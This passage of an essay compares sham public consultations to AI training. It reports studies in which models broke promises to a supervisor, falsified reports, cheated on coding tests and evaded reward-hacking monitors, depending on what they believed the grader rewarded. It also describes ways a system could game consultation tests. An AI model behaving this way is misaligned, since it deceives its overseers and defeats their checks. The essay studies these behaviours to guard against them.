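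Depot siting is harder to test than arithmetic, which has right answers, because somebody has to decide in advance which objections should be decisive. A procedural target was meant to avoid that kind of judgment about outcomes. People who disagree about the best site can still agree that trapping the ambulances counts heavily against one, which makes this less of a problem. But the test works best on clear factual objections. It is much harder to write a pair about whether a depot would spoil the character of a street, and residents may care about that just as much.

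### Models that learn to please their grader

A model that can recognize these tests could pass them and still ignore people at other times. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies how far models act on their beliefs about graders. It uses checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

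A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developer.

Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who demand honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise.

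| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. A developer who tested only under that belief would have concluded that training was making the model more honest. In the same way, a system could seem to get better at consulting people while its willingness to consult depended more and more on the grader.

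A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result. On harmless matters of coding style, later checkpoints also sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or the law, though the trend was weaker on some tasks. When the choice was between two other parties, the model's choices changed little during training.

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Cheating increased one model's average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. Another model's shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

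The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, so it may not generalize. In December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the method did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. Perhaps Olmo's training doesn't produce the effect. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable measurements, and they warn that a null result on a new model can be hard to interpret.

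Reward-seeking doesn't always lead to bad behavior. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could cheat on a coding test but doesn't because it expects a grader to catch it. Similarly, the depot system might take residents seriously only because it expects paired tests. The residents would still get a real consultation, as they would from a company that moves its plant only because a regulator is watching. But they would lose it if the system concluded that nobody was checking or that the grader now rewarded speed.

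### How a habit spreads in training

Training can make deciding first more common even though the grader never rewards it as such. Soubki and colleagues describe the process with an equation that biologists use for natural selection, the Price equation. If each output keeps the same trait score from one training step to the next, then:

Change in the trait's average level = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and *ω* is the output's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with the trait tend to become more likely.

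Suppose the depot system decides first in half of its runs (*s* = 1) and listens in the other half (*s* = 0). A training step makes the decide-first runs 1.02 times as likely and the listening runs 0.98 times as likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.02 − 0.5, or 0.01, so the share of runs that decide first rises from 50 to 51 percent. If every step changes the odds by the same factor, the share reaches about 98 percent after 100 steps, so even a 0.3-point penalty can have a large effect.

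Soubki and colleagues checked the equation on a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, rewarding only the quality of the responses. Traits that tended to accompany quality still became more common, and those that tended to accompany poor responses became rarer. Training could not create a trait that no response had to begin with. In their experiments with the small language model, the equation also closely tracked how much wrong hints influenced the model as training went on.

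*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. In the depot example, the cause is the 0.3 points lost by listening. The developer could remove that loss by allowing extra time for cases with many replies, which might work better than adding a penalty for ignoring people.

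Hu and colleagues note that penalizing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models, this prevented reward hacking, including some that the monitor could not detect. Nobody seems to have tried the method on sham consultations, and it would need a monitor that can recognize at least some of them.

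More varied training, a common remedy for narrow habits, may not help here. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A plausible reason, given by Højmark and colleagues, is that following the grader's preferences scores well on many kinds of task. A developer might add consultations about depots, clinics and school timetables to teach a general habit of listening, but the system might instead learn to follow the grader's preferences, because all of these exercises are graded.

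A system that learns to listen in training must also listen in cases it never trained on. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, model this as an economic problem. A trainer prescribes actions in a limited set of situations, the agent's preferences shift in response, and those preferences govern what it does everywhere else. They find that the best training generally over-corrects, prescribing actions that go further than the trainer wants, because the agent's preferences move only part of the way.

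For the depot system, this could mean training it to give objections more weight than they deserve. That would conflict with the pairs that penalize yielding too easily. It is also risky if the developer doesn't know how the system's behavior will carry over, since Gao and Wolitzky find that a sufficiently pessimistic trainer may do better to under-correct or not train at all.

### From siting to design

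Central Maine Power spoke of five possible sites but built its weather tower on only one. An AI system that chooses depot sites could likewise list five and work out the details of only one, so its developer should require at least two plans complete enough to build. Testers can check the second plan by telling the system, after it has written its report, that the owner of its preferred site has sold the land. If the backup site turns out to lack road access, it was not a real alternative when the system wrote the report.

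The company also never told the public what would make it choose another site. An AI developer can test whether a system would change course by having it list the conditions under which it would do so before it hears from anyone, then giving it evidence that meets one of them. The system could game this test by listing only conditions that will never occur, so testers should compare its list with the objections residents raise.

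In Boyce, residents got their town hall after the board had approved the data center. An AI system choosing a depot site might also consult too late, though less visibly, because some models' answers can be predicted before they write any reasoning. It is probably better to show the system residents' views before the city's preferred site. The developer can also withhold the tools for signing contracts or sending announcements until the consultation ends. To measure how much timing matters, testers can raise the same objection before the system drafts its recommendation in some runs and afterward in others, then compare how often the objection changes the result.

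The Kincardine repository project ended because the Saugeen Ojibway Nation had the power to refuse it. The equivalent for an AI agent is software that prevents it from acting until a particular person or group approves. This is the most reliable of these safeguards because it doesn't depend on the training having worked. But the approvers need information that doesn't come from the system. If the system writes the only summary they see, it can make refusal look unattractive, much as the estimated cost of cancelling did in the Stuttgart 21 referendum.

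These safeguards don't settle who decides what the public is asked. When AI companies ask the public how their models should behave, they have usually already decided a good deal. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Participants could influence the wording and priority of the rules, but not whether to build such a chatbot or train it on a written list of rules. Anthropic did later add a principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for its public models.

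### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody could rerun the Searsport siting with a candid power company, but a developer can run the depot case a thousand times in an afternoon, changing one sentence each time, to see whether objections change the AI's decision.

An AI system also has less reason to defend its first choice. It has not bought options on land or spent two years on engineering drawings, and it can easily discard a draft. Most of the usual practical excuses for deciding first therefore don't apply, except for the small losses of time and accuracy in the grader example. Agents are a partial exception, because they can spend money or send messages that are hard to take back.

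Because no money or land is involved, the most visible signs of a settled choice, such as the weather tower on Sears Island, are also missing. A model's commitment may exist only as a pattern in its activations or a tendency that shows up over hundreds of runs. A city council that reads one report has less evidence of a settled choice than the residents of Searsport had, unless somebody gives it the results of the paired tests.

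An AI system may consult people it has invented. A language model can write letters from a shopkeeper, a parent and a bus driver, then answer all three. This may help it find problems it had missed. But the system determines which objections are raised and how strongly, as if Central Maine Power had written its opponents' speeches. A simulated resident also won't mention the ambulance exit if the model has no information about it.

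Simulated residents can't do much about being ignored, either. Real residents found documents, sued, voted out councils and blocked roads, and in doing so exposed much of what is now known about sham consultations. A simulated hearing also gives no real person the chance to speak, which made procedures seem fairer in the experiments on voice. If a developer trains a system entirely on simulated parties, the paired tests have to catch the kinds of problems that angry residents caught at Searsport and Wilsonville, and they will catch only those that somebody thought to test for.

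The comparison holds up best on incentives. An official, a company or a training process that rewards the record of a consultation will tend to get the record, but not necessarily a real consultation. This can happen in both settings without anyone intending to deceive.

### Do only outcomes matter?

Some people would reject procedural targets altogether. They might argue that if the depot ends up in the best place, it doesn't matter that the system ignored everybody, and that careful consultation doesn't make a bad site any better. On this view, developers should train systems to produce good results and not worry about how the systems reach them.

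Kazeev and Phan (2026) defend a related view in *Position*, that aggregated human preferences are the wrong target for AI. They argue that values can make societies thrive or fail, and that some of the values people hold have produced failed states and extreme inequality. They would train AI to meet a fixed minimum standard of competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, regardless of what surveys of people's preferences found.

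One reply is that the system often needs people's help to find the good outcome. In the depot example, a resident knew about the ambulance exit, which the city's map did not show. But if listening is only a way to gather facts, a system with better maps could do without it.

The more important reply draws on *Justice After Identity* (2026), which argues that the problem is how to decide which values should govern relationships among people who disagree. To score the depot by its outcome, a developer first has to decide how many minutes of saved travel are worth a noisy night for the neighbors. Writing that number into the grader settles much of the decision before anyone in the city has spoken, and the system can then only announce and defend the result.

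A fair process doesn't escape this entirely, since somebody also has to choose the process. In the depot case, the developer decides who counts as affected and which objections are decisive. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the broader point that agreement on a procedure leaves other sources of misalignment in place. People could accept every step of the depot consultation and still have a system that miscalculates the bus routes.

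The choice between outcomes and process probably depends on whether people can recognize a good result. Engineers can check whether the ground will support a depot, so there is little point in consulting the neighbors about that. But no one can check in the same way which street should get the noise. A developer can have the system rule out sites that are unsafe or illegal, then use a process to choose among the rest. Kazeev and Phan's position allows this, because they accept a wide range of tradeoffs between values above their floor.
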